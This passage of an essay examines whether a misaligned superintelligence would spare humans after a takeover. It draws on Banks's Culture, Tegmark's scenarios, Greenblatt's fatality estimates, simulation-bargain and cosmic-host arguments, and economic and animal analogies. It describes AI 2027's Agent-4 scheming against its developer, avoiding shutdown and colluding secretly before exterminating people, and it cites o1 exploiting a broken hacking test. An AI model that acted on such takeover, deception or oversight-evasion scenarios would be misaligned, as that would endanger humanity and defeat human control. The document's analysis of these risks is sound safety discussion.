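In a 2018 post, Musk called himself "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks", as quoted in Literary Hub's *Elon Musk Just Doesn’t Understand the Sci-Fi Visions of Iain M. Banks* (2025). His company SpaceX lands rockets on floating platforms named after Culture ships, such as *Of Course I Still Love You*. His family office is called Excession, according to Boucher and McAvan. Language Log's *The future of AI* reports that he told a Paris audience in 2024 that AI would probably bring about Banks's "space socialism".

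Other technology leaders share his taste. Boucher and McAvan note that Jeff Bezos called Banks a huge personal favourite when Amazon planned a television series based on the novels, and that Mark Zuckerberg chose *The Player of Games* for his book club. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has called the Culture "the best picture of a post-AGI future", meaning one in which machines have matched humans in general intelligence.

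At the end of *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei writes that Gurgeh's victory in *The Player of Games* shows that the Culture's values are a winning strategy, even in a game designed by a society built on ruthless competition. He thinks those values win because they come from many small moral decisions that are hard to argue with, such as deciding that children shouldn't die of preventable diseases. He expects such intuitions to lead to the rule of law and democracy, and thinks AI can help people get there sooner.

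The passage leaves out the Minds, who chose Gurgeh for the mission, had him blackmailed and hid the mission's purpose from him. The Culture also has no laws, and its democracy works only as long as the machines cooperate. Amodei is writing about the Culture's values, not its government, and he apologises in a footnote for bringing in science fiction. Gurgeh's victory is still poor evidence that decent values tend to prevail, because Banks decided who would win the game and, within the story, the empire falls to a covert operation by a much stronger power.

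In *machina deus*, the investor Albert Wenger objects to the reference to the Culture in Amodei's essay. He sees in the essay a longing to submit to gods, and warns that gods, "once called, may be impossible to get rid of". This seems unfair, because Amodei argues for individual autonomy and stronger democracies, but it is a reasonable objection to using the Culture as a model for either.

Most of the criticism concerns politics. Literary Hub treats Musk as a "bad fan", someone who admires a work but misses its point, and Blood Knife observes that people like Bezos and Musk would be irrelevant in the Culture. Banks would probably have agreed, since he told Roberts that he pretty much despised American libertarianism, and described the Culture as "hippy commies with hyper-weapons".

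Boucher and McAvan argue that executives read Banks's ambivalent, ironic novels as a blueprint, and that the promise of a Culture-like future helps to excuse lost jobs and weakened democracy now. They compare this with Special Circumstances, the secret service within Contact that breaks the Culture's rules for good ends. But a book recommendation or the name of a landing platform can't show that Banks influenced any company decision.

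These readers also aren't clearly wrong to see the Culture as a happy future, since Banks saw it that way too. He hoped that humans might stumble into utopia partly by inventing AIs "smarter and more decent than we are". Boucher and McAvan themselves say that the novels make rule by superintelligent machines seem normal, so an executive who finds the idea attractive is responding to something in the books. The Culture is least useful to these readers on the problem their companies face, which is how to build a kind AI, because Banks could write about kind Minds without knowing how anyone had made the first one.

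## Would an AI that cares little for humans spare them?

Banks's Minds keep people because they are fond of them. Developers might instead build an AI that is more powerful than all of humanity and has little or no such fondness. Researchers disagree about whether people would survive under it. Many on both sides accept that sparing humanity would take very little of the AI's resources, but they disagree about whether that is enough for the AI to do it.

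### Zookeepers and corgis

Max Tegmark described twelve possible futures in his book *Life 3.0* (2017), which Conn (2017) summarises in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*. In the one he calls Zookeeper, an omnipotent AI keeps some humans around, and they feel like zoo animals and lament their fate.

| Who is in control | Tegmark's scenarios |
|---|---|
| An AI, with humans living under it | Benevolent Dictator, Protector God, Gatekeeper, Zookeeper |
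| An AI, after humans have gone | Conquerors, Descendants |
| Humans, alone or alongside superintelligences | Enslaved God, Libertarian Utopia |
| Nobody builds a superintelligence | Egalitarian Utopia, 1984, Reversion, Self-destruction |

Benevolent Dictator and Protector God are caretaker scenarios. The dictator openly enforces strict rules that most people welcome, while the protector hides so well that many people doubt it exists, much like Asimov's Machines. The Gatekeeper interferes only to stop anyone from creating a second superintelligence. The Zookeeper has more in common with the Conquerors, who get rid of humans as a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources. Neither tries to make people's lives go well, but the Zookeeper spares people because it sees some point in having them around.

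AI 2027, a scenario that forecasters published in April 2025, has a "race" ending in which the AI kills people and keeps humanlike creatures. A fictional American company builds Agent-4, an AI that wants to keep doing research, gain influence and avoid being shut down. It cares about human preferences about as much as most people care about those of insects. The company finds signs that Agent-4 is working against it, but a committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 because a Chinese rival is only months behind. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, which later strikes a secret bargain with the Chinese AI. The bargain produces a new AI, Consensus-1, which runs a booming robot economy, and people live in luxury for a time.

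In mid-2030, Consensus-1 finds that people are in the way of its factories and solar panels. It kills most of them within hours with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies for study or revival. The Earth fills with laboratories and data centres, where bioengineered human-like creatures sit in something like offices, look at readouts all day and excitedly approve of everything. They are to humans "what corgis are to wolves", and they exist because their approval satisfies some of Agent-4's drives. Agent-4 presumably acquired these drives in training, when it had to produce work that its overseers would approve of, and it can now satisfy them without humans.

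### What sparing the Earth would cost

A superintelligence that wanted as much energy as possible might surround the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere). It could keep the Earth alive by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach it. The Earth has a radius *r* of about 6.4 million metres and lies at a distance *d* of about 150 billion metres from the Sun. At that distance, sunlight spreads over a sphere of area 4π*d*², and the Earth blocks a disc of area π*r*². The Earth therefore intercepts *r*²/(4*d*²) of the Sun's light, or about 4.5 parts in ten billion.

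The gap would have to follow the Earth around its orbit. If the AI left a permanent ring open instead, it would lose about 43 millionths of the sunlight, which is very little but nearly 100,000 times as much as it would lose with a moving gap. A larger difficulty, raised in *On Eating the Sun*, is that a superintelligence might want the Sun's "nutritious" matter for building computers as well as its light, since the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. A gap would then be useless, and to spare humanity the AI would have to leave the whole Sun alone or light the Earth with a lamp.

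Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), thinks sparing humans would mainly delay the AI. An AI that built factories as fast as it could might boil the oceans or take the biosphere apart for materials. Keeping the planet habitable for people would delay its expansion, probably by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. The delay matters only because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies keep moving out of reach. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* puts the number of galaxies still reachable at about 4 billion. Greenblatt estimates that the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually obtain. If it kept people only as uploads, as CelestAI does, it might lose about a trillionth.

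Sparing humans might take so little of an AI's resources that even a minute concern for them could be enough. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued this for years. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly nice* recalls his view that an AI may plausibly be somewhat kind to people, as people are to animals. The world economy produces a little over $100 trillion a year, so a trillionth of it is about $100. Humanity spends far more than that on protecting a single species of frog. An AI might pick up a similar concern from the human writing it learned from, or by accident.

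### Why a small cost may still be too high

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky compares a superintelligence to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion. Earth receives about the same fraction of the Sun's light as $77 is of that fortune, and Arnault will not send you $77 just because he would hardly miss it. He could make about 2.2 billion gifts of that size before he ran out of money, but there are far more than 2.2 billion things he could spend $77 on, and he pays for the ones he wants.

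Yudkowsky later explained that he was refuting only the argument that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big, which is popular among people who want AI to advance as fast as possible. He is right that the solar system's size is no reason to expect this. If the AI cared about people, it could keep them alive in a much smaller solar system, since eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If it didn't care, it would have no reason to let even that much sunlight through. But Christiano and Greenblatt also think the AI may well care a little, and in that case it matters a great deal that keeping people alive would take so few resources.

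Yudkowsky also assumes in his comparison that the AI wants all the sunlight, but it might be content with a few gigawatts. He replies that an easygoing AI would not be the last one built. If an AI escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would call it a failure and train another. Companies want AIs that solve hard problems, and training for that tends to produce persistence. His example is OpenAI's o1 model, which in 2024 was given a hacking test whose target had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test's software, restarted the target and got the answer from it. An AI with a hundred wishes would still want all the sunlight if more energy could always help it satisfy just one of them a bit better.

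Even if an AI does care a little about humans, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), expects that preference to come out distorted, so that living people would not be the best way to satisfy it. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, on the book's companion site, illustrates this with an AI that loves symmetry. People are fairly symmetrical, but the AI could rearrange their atoms into something more symmetrical. Even if it insisted on humans, it could clone the most symmetrical one and store the copies using few resources. Similarly, farmers who wanted eggs and meat bred some chickens with breasts so heavy that the birds can't walk. A preference for human approval, distorted in this way, might produce the office creatures in AI 2027.

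Soares's reply works well if the AI wants as much as possible of some quality that people happen to have, but it is weaker if the AI is reluctant to destroy things that already exist. Someone who doesn't want to run over a neighbour's cat would not be satisfied by breeding a better cat. Developers train AIs not to harm users, and a remnant of that training might be a reluctance of this kind that protects the people alive now.

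A reader who commented on Greenblatt's notes doubted that an AI that seized power would care even a little about people. To make an AI care about people for their own sake, developers would have to get so much right that it probably wouldn't seize power at all. This seems too confident. Human conquerors have often been willing to take a country but not to kill everyone in it, and partly successful training could produce a similar mixture in an AI, though nobody knows how often it would.

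### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of the people alive at the time would die, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25 per cent. He calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic.

He starts with industrial expansion. He gives an 85 per cent chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because it cares or because some other power would reward it, and a 20 per cent chance that a small motive isn't enough. The chance that people survive the expansion is then 0.85 × 0.8, or roughly 70 per cent. He also gives a 30 per cent chance of a much stronger motive, which raises the estimate slightly.

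A small motive to spare humans could fail in three ways. The AI might be too impatient to accept even a month's delay. Several AIs might be racing one another, and any that slowed down for people's sake would lose a large share of everything to its rivals. Or the AI might never get around to acting on the motive. Greenblatt points out that human organisations are very bad at carrying out tiny priorities unrelated to their main work, even when these take few resources, though he thinks an AI reorganising a whole planet would be better placed to do so.

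| Cause of death | How many die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| The AI wants people dead or drastically altered | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | About 25% of people on average | 5% |

The chances of extinction add up to about 25 per cent. In the other 75 per cent of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35 per cent of people to die, so the expected death toll is about half of humanity. A faint concern for people is unlikely to prevent the deaths in the takeover itself. An AI only slightly stronger than its opponents might need to kill a great many of them to be sure of winning, and it would accept a worse chance only if it valued human lives highly. People might therefore be in more danger from a moderately powerful AI than from an overwhelmingly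 powerful one.

Greenblatt also defines death broadly. His definition includes uploading people who would object to it, but not people who would endorse it. It also includes altering people without their consent so much that they become someone very different, for instance by rewiring everyone to approve of the AI. By this standard, Williamson's humanoids kill Sledge when they operate on him.

The result depends heavily on Greenblatt's 85 per cent chance that an AI would care at least a little about people. The reader who commented on the notes put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. At 15 per cent, with Greenblatt's other figures for industrial expansion unchanged, people would have only about a one in eight chance of surviving the expansion. Both figures are guesses, because no experiment has measured how a superintelligence would regard people. But Soares would need to be very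 sure of his view of AI psychology to give a small caring motive almost no chance, and such certainty is hard to justify because training can leave odd preferences behind in many ways. For the same reason, it is hard to be confident that an AI's preference about people would be kind.

### Sparing people for someone else's sake

An AI that cared nothing for people might still spare them because some other power cared about them. Proposals for how this could happen differ in what the AI must believe and how it makes decisions.

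The simplest reason for such an AI to spare humans is that it might be able to sell them. If it expects to meet aliens one day, it might keep humans, or scans of them, in case the aliens would pay for them. This reasoning requires only *causal decision theory*, under which an agent chooses the act that will bring about the best results. Soares accepts that this could happen but doubts that it is likely, and he notes that most versions begin with something people would ordinarily call death. The aliens might revive a stored mind billions of years later in a zoo of their own, run many copies of it, or change it first.

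Aliens might also judge the AI by how it had treated its creators, and refuse to cooperate with it if it had killed them. This could give the AI a reason to spare humans, but the aliens would need proof that it had. An AI that could forge convincing records might kill everyone and fake the evidence, or keep a few people alive and alter them to look content. Even if its kindness were real, the aliens could infer little from an act that used only a billionth of its resources about how it would treat them when more was at stake.

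A more elaborate proposal uses simulations. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, sets out a bargain that humanity could offer if it succeeds in building an aligned superintelligence:

1. The successful humans settle a large part of the universe and use some of it to simulate many societies on the verge of creating powerful AI.
2. In some simulations a misaligned AI takes over. It is clever enough to do that, but not yet clever enough to tell that its world is a simulation.
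3. If it leaves people free on Earth and alters itself so that it can never harm them, the humans reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it harms people, or first tries to find out whether it is in a simulation, the best it can expect is a computer to run on.
4. A misaligned AI that takes over the real Earth can't tell which situation it is in, so it spares people in case it is being tested.

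Let *p* be the probability the AI assigns to being in one of these simulations. Sparing people gains it ten planets with probability *p* and loses it one planet with probability 1 − *p*, so it expects to gain if 10*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/11. An AI that is unsure whether it is in a simulation can reach this conclusion by causal reasoning, because if it is in one, sparing people causes the reward.

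The offer of ten planets may be far too low. If sparing people delays the AI's expansion, it could lose much more than one planet. Losing a billionth of 4 billion galaxies would mean losing four galaxies, and even a hundredth of that is several billion stars. The simulators could offer more, since a few galaxies would still be a tiny part of what they owned, but they would have to be willing to give that much to each AI that passed the test. The AI would also have to consider other possible simulators, including some who might reward it for being ruthless.

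Matolcsi regards the bargain as basically the same as *acausal trade*, in which two parties who can never communicate each predict what the other will do and act as if they had agreed. The humans in a world where alignment succeeded would give some planets to the kind of AI that had taken over elsewhere, and that AI would spare the people in its own world. When no simulation is involved, a purely causal reasoner would refuse, because nothing it does can affect the other world. *Evidential decision theory* tells an agent to choose the act it would be happiest to learn it had chosen. An AI following it might spare people because doing so would be good evidence that humans elsewhere were giving planets to its kind of AI. *Functional decision theory* tells an agent to choose as if it were settling the output of its decision procedure everywhere anyone runs or predicts it. An AI that reasoned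 this way could spare people because humans elsewhere would give its kind of AI planets if they predicted that it would be merciful.

Soares objects that the successful worlds may be too rare to offer the AI enough. If humanity is 75 coin-flips of quantum luck away from success, the successful worlds carry 1/2^75 of the weight, or about one part in 4 × 10^22. With 4 billion reachable galaxies of perhaps 100 billion stars each, everything the survivors owned would then be worth about a hundredth of one star to the AI. Matolcsi thinks success is much more likely than that, especially if we count the ways history could have gone over the past 200 years. Soares also doubts that the survivors could guess what a strange AI elsewhere would want. The simulators avoid this problem, since they can watch the AI and let it use its planets as it likes. Soares's last objection is that the survivors might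 prefer to use the planets for something else. Matolcsi replies that a few willing people could provide enough planets, and that he intends to be one of those people.

The argument is ingenious, but it works only if the AI takes a distant possibility seriously and binds itself permanently before investigating. An AI that was confident it was in the real world, or that distrusted this kind of reasoning, would do neither. Even if the bargain works, people in the successful world lose the use of every planet given to a merciful AI.

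### The cosmic host

Nick Bostrom makes a broader version of the argument without specifying a reward. His draft manuscript *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) uses "cosmic host" for whatever powers have the most influence over everything that exists, which could be galactic civilisations, superintelligences, the operators of a simulation or a god. He thinks a host probably exists, because there are several independent ways for there to be one. For instance, the universe may be infinite, and would then contain infinitely many advanced civilisations.

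Some places may be beyond the host's direct control, perhaps because they are too far away, but the host might still care what happens there. It could influence events there by predicting how an AI near Earth will behave and acting on that prediction in places it does control. If the AI cared about the places the host controls, it would have a reason to behave as the host wished. The host's members might also have settled on shared norms, either because advanced societies come to want similar things or because they have learned to coordinate. An AI would then have a prudential reason to obey those norms, much as a newcomer to a country has reason to obey its laws.

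A causal reasoner could follow this argument if it expected to meet the host one day or suspected that it was in the host's simulation. If the AI and the host can never affect each other, the AI would again need something like evidential or functional decision theory. A more serious problem is that the argument protects people only if the host's norms do. Bostrom mainly advises humans to build AIs that respect whatever the norms turn out to be, and he warns that concern for the human species alone may be objectionable. A host might forbid an AI to kill its creators, or might have no rule about it. *What can we say about the cosmic host* criticises the framework for assuming too much about what advanced AIs want, whether aliens expand and whether such different minds would come to think alike. And if the zoo hypothesis is right, the aliens are keeping silent, so an AI has no instructions from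 them.

### Lessons from rulers and subjects

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), the economist Henry Thompson looks for restraint in the history of strong rulers and weak subjects. He models an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants something people produce, such as zinc for paperclips. He then removes people's protections one at a time.

If a government can punish theft severely enough, the AI trades instead of stealing. If no government can, but there are several rival AIs, people can move away from the greediest one, so each AI takes less to keep them. If people can't leave, a single dominant AI may still take only part of what they have, because people who lose everything stop producing. The economist Mancur Olson used this idea to explain why a settled autocrat taxes subjects whom a roving bandit would rob of everything. If the AI has only one chance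 to take anything, people can produce just enough to live on. The AI then finds nothing worth stealing and must pay in advance for future goods. Thompson takes this last case from a study of raiders and their victims in precolonial west central Africa.

Suppose the single dominant AI can either seize 100 units of zinc this year and only 10 in every later year, because discouraged people produce less, or tax people 40 units every year. Let *δ* be the value it places today on a unit it will receive next year. Under Thompson's condition, the AI taxes if *δ* times 90, the drop in takings after the first year of seizing, is at least 60, the amount it gives up this year by taxing, so *δ* must be at least two-thirds. Thompson expects an AI with no natural lifespan to be very patient, and concludes that the worst outcome requires that people can neither punish the AI nor leave, and that the AI is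 short-sighted.

The model assumes that people produce something worth having. If the AI could seize the 100 units, replace the people with machines and get 50 units every year from the same land, it would do better by stealing however patient it was, since 50 is more than the 40 it could collect in tax. Thompson allows for an AI that needs nothing from people, and suggests that they could pay it to limit the damage, but they would need to have something it wanted. Subjects could restrain Olson's autocrat only because he had no other way to get a harvest.

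This assumption also explains why Thompson and Greenblatt reach opposite conclusions about competition. If people are productive, rival AIs compete for them, so people gain from having more than one ruler. But if people are only in the way, competition makes their deaths more likely, because an AI that slows down to protect them falls behind.

The two sides disagree about promises for a similar reason. Thompson thinks a dominant AI might bind itself to a fixed tax, because people who trusted it would produce more. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep its word, since nobody could punish it for breaking it. Both can be right at different stages, because an AI has a motive to honour a bargain while it wants something that people could withhold, and loses that motive once it can supply everything itself.

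### Survival without power

Most of these writers agree that survival on such terms would probably mean *permanent disempowerment*, in which humanity survives but never regains control over its future. Greenblatt expects a takeover to make the long-run future much worse even if nobody dies. Soares thinks people could at best end up something like zoo animals. Christiano thinks a takeover would have about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people, and would be a serious and irreversible mistake even if it didn't.

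*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* gives the most hopeful account of such a life. It considers this outcome likely if AIs have even the slight regard for people that would lead humans to save a civilisation of intelligent octopuses from dying out when doing so was safe and took few resources. The AIs would have no use for people, so they would have no reason to exploit them the way farmers exploit chickens. With a superintelligence managing it, even a small allotment of matter could support very good lives. But the size of the allotment would limit how many people could live, how far any of them could develop and how long their civilisation could last after the stars burned out.

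A reader commenting on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* objected that people would survive without a real share of power only if the AIs' concern for them fell within a narrow range. If the AIs cared slightly less, people would die out, and if they cared slightly more, people would get that share. The range may be wider than that, because keeping people alive would take a billionth of the AIs' resources or less. Many degrees of concern would be enough for the AIs to do that but far too small for them to share control.

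The AI would also give up much more than people received. If it delayed its expansion for a month, it might lose billions of stars, but the people it spared would get only one planet, or room on a computer. They could not offer to leave that planet sooner in exchange for a few of the stars, because an AI strong enough to spare them on these terms would not need to negotiate.

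## What reason a superior power could have to keep humans

An AI that doesn't need to negotiate with people would still need a reason to keep them. The stories and arguments offer five: people may be useful to the keeper, they may interest it, its makers may have given it a duty towards them, it may be fond of them, or it may want to satisfy an outside power that cares about them. Many keepers have several reasons, so the table gives the main one for each.

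| Keeper | Main reason | Who sets the terms | Exit | What would end the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wells's Martians | Use: food | The Martians | Hiding underground | Disease, which kills the Martians |
| Williamson's humanoids | Duty: the Prime Directive | The central brain | None | Destroying the brain, which Sledge fails to do |
| Asimov's Machines | Duty: the First Law | The Machines, in secret | Ignoring their advice, which they allow for | A judgement by the Machines that humanity no longer needs them |
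| Clarke's Overlords | Outside pressure: the Overmind's orders | The Overmind | None | The children's transformation |
| Butler's Oankali | Use: genes | The Oankali, by consensus | Childless villages, later Mars | A complete merger of the two species |
| The Talosians | Use: labour | The Talosians | None until they give up | Captives who would rather die |
| Kubrick's beings | Curiosity | The beings | None | The end of their study |
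| Ball's hidden aliens | Curiosity, or respect for natural development | The aliens | Unknown | Contact by a single dissenter |
| Prime Intellect | Duty: Asimov's Laws | Prime Intellect | None, since even death is temporary | An argument about who counts as human |
| CelestAI | Duty: the goal its programmer wrote | CelestAI | Refusing to upload; none afterwards | Nothing that people could do |
| The Culture's Minds | Affection | The Minds, with some voting | Leaving the Culture | A change in the Minds' values |
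| Consensus-1 in AI 2027 | Use: approval, which substitutes can supply | Consensus-1 | None | People getting in the way of its factories |
| An AI with slight concern for people | Affection or outside pressure | The AI | None | A use for the resources that it values more |

Of the keepers discussed here, only the Minds freely let people leave, and the Minds don't need them. A keeper that needs people loses something whenever one leaves, and a keeper with a duty to protect people fails in that duty when it lets one go.

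### How the reasons change as the keeper grows stronger

A keeper may be only slightly stronger than humanity when it takes over but vastly stronger a few years later, and by then its original reason for keeping people may no longer apply.

Outside pressure protects humans only until the keeper outgrows the outsiders and no longer fears them or wants anything from them. The pressure lasts longer when the keeper can't tell how strong the outsiders are, as in the bargain where an AI spares people in case it is in a simulation. Curiosity also tends to weaken as a reason to keep humans, because a more capable keeper learns faster and needs fewer living subjects. Musk's claim that a curious AI would protect humanity therefore depends on people continuing to surprise it.

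A duty toward humans doesn't weaken as the keeper grows more powerful, but a stronger keeper carries it out more thoroughly, so any mistake in the duty matters more. The humanoids' directive, for example, would have been harmless in a machine that could only sweep floors.

A keeper that cares about people can do more for them as it grows richer. If it would give up a billionth of its wealth for them, it can do very little while it is poor, but once it controls a solar system, that fraction could include the sunlight that reaches the Earth. That affection still has to survive the changes that make the keeper more powerful. An AI that cares about people has some reason to preserve that concern when it modifies itself, much as a parent would refuse a pill that removed all love for their child.

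Usefulness seems at first to be the most dependable reason for a superior power to keep humans, because it doesn't require the power to be kind. Many people therefore expect trade to protect humans, even from an AI that can do everything better than humans can.

### Comparative advantage and the cost of staying alive

This expectation comes from the principle of *comparative advantage*, which the economist David Ricardo made famous in 1817. Two parties can gain by dividing the work even if one is better at every job. Suppose one of the keeper's machines can make 100 circuit boards or sort 50 loads of scrap in a day, while a person can make 1 board or sort 5 loads. In the time it takes to sort one load, the machine could make 2 boards, but the person could make only a fifth of a board. If the person sorts 5 loads, the machine saves a tenth of a day and can make 10 more boards. If the keeper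 gave the person 5 of those boards, both would gain, since the person could have made only 1 board alone.

But this calculation leaves out the energy, land and materials needed to keep the person alive, which the keeper could use to run more machines. The person saves a tenth of a day of machine time, or 10 boards, so the keeper gains only if the person's daily upkeep would run a machine for less than that. If it would run a machine for 2 per cent of a day, the keeper gives up 2 boards and gains 8 overall. If it would run one for a quarter of a day, the keeper gives up 25 boards and loses 15 overall, every day it keeps the person. Comparative advantage shows which job a person should do, but not whether the work is worth more to the keeper than the resources the person uses.

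An advanced AI could see keeping humans alive as a very poor use of energy. A reader commenting on *What about the horses* says a person needs at least about 100 watts, and asks what happens when 10 watts can run an AI that is better than the best humans at everything. The gap grows when food production is included, because crops typically store about 1 per cent of the sunlight that falls on them, while solar panels turn about 20 per cent into electricity. Land that grows 100 watts' worth of food could therefore supply about 2,000 watts of electricity, enough for 200 of these AIs.

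The keeper can also make more machines quickly, whereas Ricardo's argument is easiest to apply when the number of workers on each side is fixed. Another reader of *What about the horses* estimates that raising a new human worker takes about 20 years and several hundred thousand dollars, while starting another copy of an AI takes about 20 minutes.

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* applies similar reasoning to an ordinary market. In its simplest model, output is *AL*^*a* *K*^*b*, where *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, and *A* is the level of technology. In a competitive market the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which is *aAL*^(*a*−1) *K*^*b*. Suppose *a* is 0.6 and AI workers multiply the supply of labour by 100. If nothing else changes, the wage falls to 100^−0.4, or about 16 per cent, of its original level. *A* would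 have to rise about sixfold to restore it.

Epoch AI's article says AI might speed up innovation enough to raise wages for many years. In the long run, it says, innovation will probably slow down, and scarce land and energy will push wages below what people need to survive. The article's guess is that there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling that low within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. It does not predict that people will starve, because they could live on dividends, welfare or charity.

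Human wages may collapse even if people stay better than AI at some tasks. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models firms in which AI workers coordinate so well that output per worker keeps rising as the firm grows. Adding people improves the firm's skills but makes coordination harder, and the coordination problem matters more in a large firm. In one of the paper's examples, large AI firms undercut the firms that employ people, and human wages fall to what people could get without those jobs.

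People would remain useful as long as there was important work that machines did badly. One reader of *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that a perfect and cheaper substitute would make it sensible to get rid of humans and use their resources for more AI labour, and another replies that "perfect substitute" is a very big assumption. Stock (2026), in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, points out that people are already working hard to build AI's data centres, chips and power stations, so a superintelligence would have little reason to remove them. He doesn't believe in the doomsday scenarios, but he sketches one in which the AI waits a century, until robots can do everything and people are no longer useful, and then switches itself off. By then people have forgotten how to live without it, and 95 per cent of them die within months.

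### The decline of the working horse

The United States had almost 26 million horses and mules in 1920, but fewer than 3.4 million in 1958. In 1966, the economist Wassily Leontief used this decline to warn of what technology might do to human workers.

*Learning more from horse employment history* explains that horses had survived earlier inventions well. A horse could pull about 50 times as much cargo on a canal as on a road, so some observers expected canals to leave many horses without work. But cheaper transport led people to ship far more goods. Railways did put competing long-distance coaches out of business. Of the 29 daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, only one was left by 1833. But passengers and freight still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Horse employment declined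 only when engines could do nearly all of a horse's jobs.

Feeding horses also took land. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, calculate that horses and mules used about 93 million acres of American cropland at the peak in 1915. Once a farmer had a tractor, the same land could grow food for people. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, which made horses cheaper to keep and slowed their replacement but did not prevent it.

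The decline in horses was gentler than the totals suggest. *Learning more from horse employment history* reports that 314,000 horses and mules disappeared from American farms in 1940, and that federally inspected plants slaughtered only 19,000 of them, or 6 per cent. Many farmers kept their old animals after buying machines, partly out of attachment. Numbers presumably fell mainly because farmers bred fewer replacements. A keeper that no longer needed people could likewise let the living grow old in comfort and allow few births. Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry* reports that the horse population reached its lowest point in the 1970s and then slowly recovered. Most of the remaining jobs, such as racing and pony rides, require an actual horse.

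*What about the horses* argues that people will do better than horses did, because a horse can't drive a tractor but people can use new machines to produce more. It also argues that people own the AIs and will spend some of the profits on things other people make. It adds that engines were better than horses by about the same factor at every task, whereas AI is far better than people at some tasks and only slightly better at others. Readers dispute this because horses could steer themselves, find their own fuel and reproduce, and engines still replaced them.

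The most important difference between people and the horses that cars replaced is that people can own property. A person with shares in an AI company could live well without a job. But this protects people only while the AIs respect human property, and a keeper strong enough to ignore property rights could leave people in much the same position as the horses.

Horses lost their jobs even though feed became cheaper. In the comments on *Learning more from horse employment history*, its author suggests that the other costs of keeping horses, such as shelter and the farmer's time, may explain this. He acknowledges that this weakens the comparison with people, because AI might make almost everything people need cheaper, not only their food.

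### The uses that authors invent

Fictional keepers often have a use for people that a more capable power would not have. The Talosians want slaves because they have forgotten how to repair their ancestors' machines. The Oankali need new genes from other species even though they can already rebuild a living body. After humans block out the sun in *The Matrix* (1999), machines keep them in capsules as a power supply.

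Keeping humans as a power supply, as the machines do in *The Matrix*, makes the least sense. All the heat a person gives off comes from food, so the machines would get more energy by burning the food. The machines also have a form of fusion, which would make the people unnecessary.

The keepers in these stories spare people because people are useful to them, though the writers could have chosen another reason. This choice assumes that human bodies or minds will always have something a superior power can't make for itself. The assumption is flattering, and it gives the captives something to withhold, as Pike does. These keepers are modelled on farmers and slave owners, who did depend on the animals or people they kept. Williamson, Roger Williams and Banks gave their keepers no need for people, so they had to explain why such a power would look after humans at all. Their stories are more useful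 for thinking about a superintelligence, which could probably find a substitute for anything a human body supplies.

### What happens to animals under human power

Animals that people find useful have become very numerous. *The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon et al., 2023) estimates that livestock weigh about 630 million tonnes and humans about 390 million. The Weizmann Institute, whose researchers led the study, puts wild land mammals at only about 20 million tonnes. A later study from the institute, *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), estimates that wild mammals, including those in the sea, weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as people and their domesticated mammals together. Wild mammals have since fallen to about 60 million tonnes, while people and domesticated mammals have grown to about 1,100 million.

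People hunted many of these wild mammals and took over the land that others lived on. Livestock escaped this fate because they were useful, but their numbers are a poor measure of how well they live. Farmers usually slaughter pigs at about six months, although a pig can live for 15 years or more. If people found a cheaper way to make meat, livestock could lose their protection, as working horses did.

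Zoos are a better comparison for a keeper that wants its animals to do well. *Compromised Survivorship in Zoo Elephants* (Clubb, Rowcliffe and colleagues, 2008) compared elephants in European zoos with a protected wild population in Kenya's Amboseli National Park and with working elephants in the Burmese timber industry.

| Female elephants | Median lifespan |
|---|---|
| African, born in zoos | 16.9 years |
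| African, Amboseli, all deaths | 35.9 years |
| African, Amboseli, natural deaths only | 56.0 years |
| Asian, born in zoos | 18.9 years |
| Asian, born in captivity, Burmese timber industry | 41.7 years |

Clubb and colleagues suggest stress and obesity as likely causes. Their zoo data covered 1960 to 2005, and elephants' lives have improved since then. The Zoological Society of London (ZSL, 2026) reports on a study it led of more than 3,000 zoo elephants. Life expectancy rose by up to 21 per cent for females and 44 per cent for males between 1960–1992 and 1992–2024. In the later period, zoo elephants survived as well as the wild and semi-wild populations in the study, or better. The researchers think larger habitats, better veterinary care and more natural herds probably helped.

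Lewis, in *Can an elephant ever really thrive in a zoo?*, objects on behalf of the campaign group Born Free that the new study's figures for wild African elephants include deaths caused by people. In Clubb and colleagues' figures, counting such deaths lowers the median lifespan at Amboseli by 20 years. Including them is fair if we want to know whether an elephant would live longer in a zoo or in today's Kenya, but misleading if we want to know what captivity does to elephants, because humans, the stronger species, have made the wild more dangerous. A keeper of humans could make the same misleading comparison by damaging the world outside its enclosures and then pointing out how long people lived inside. Lewis also notes that infant survival was still lower in zoos for African females and for Asian elephants of both sexes.

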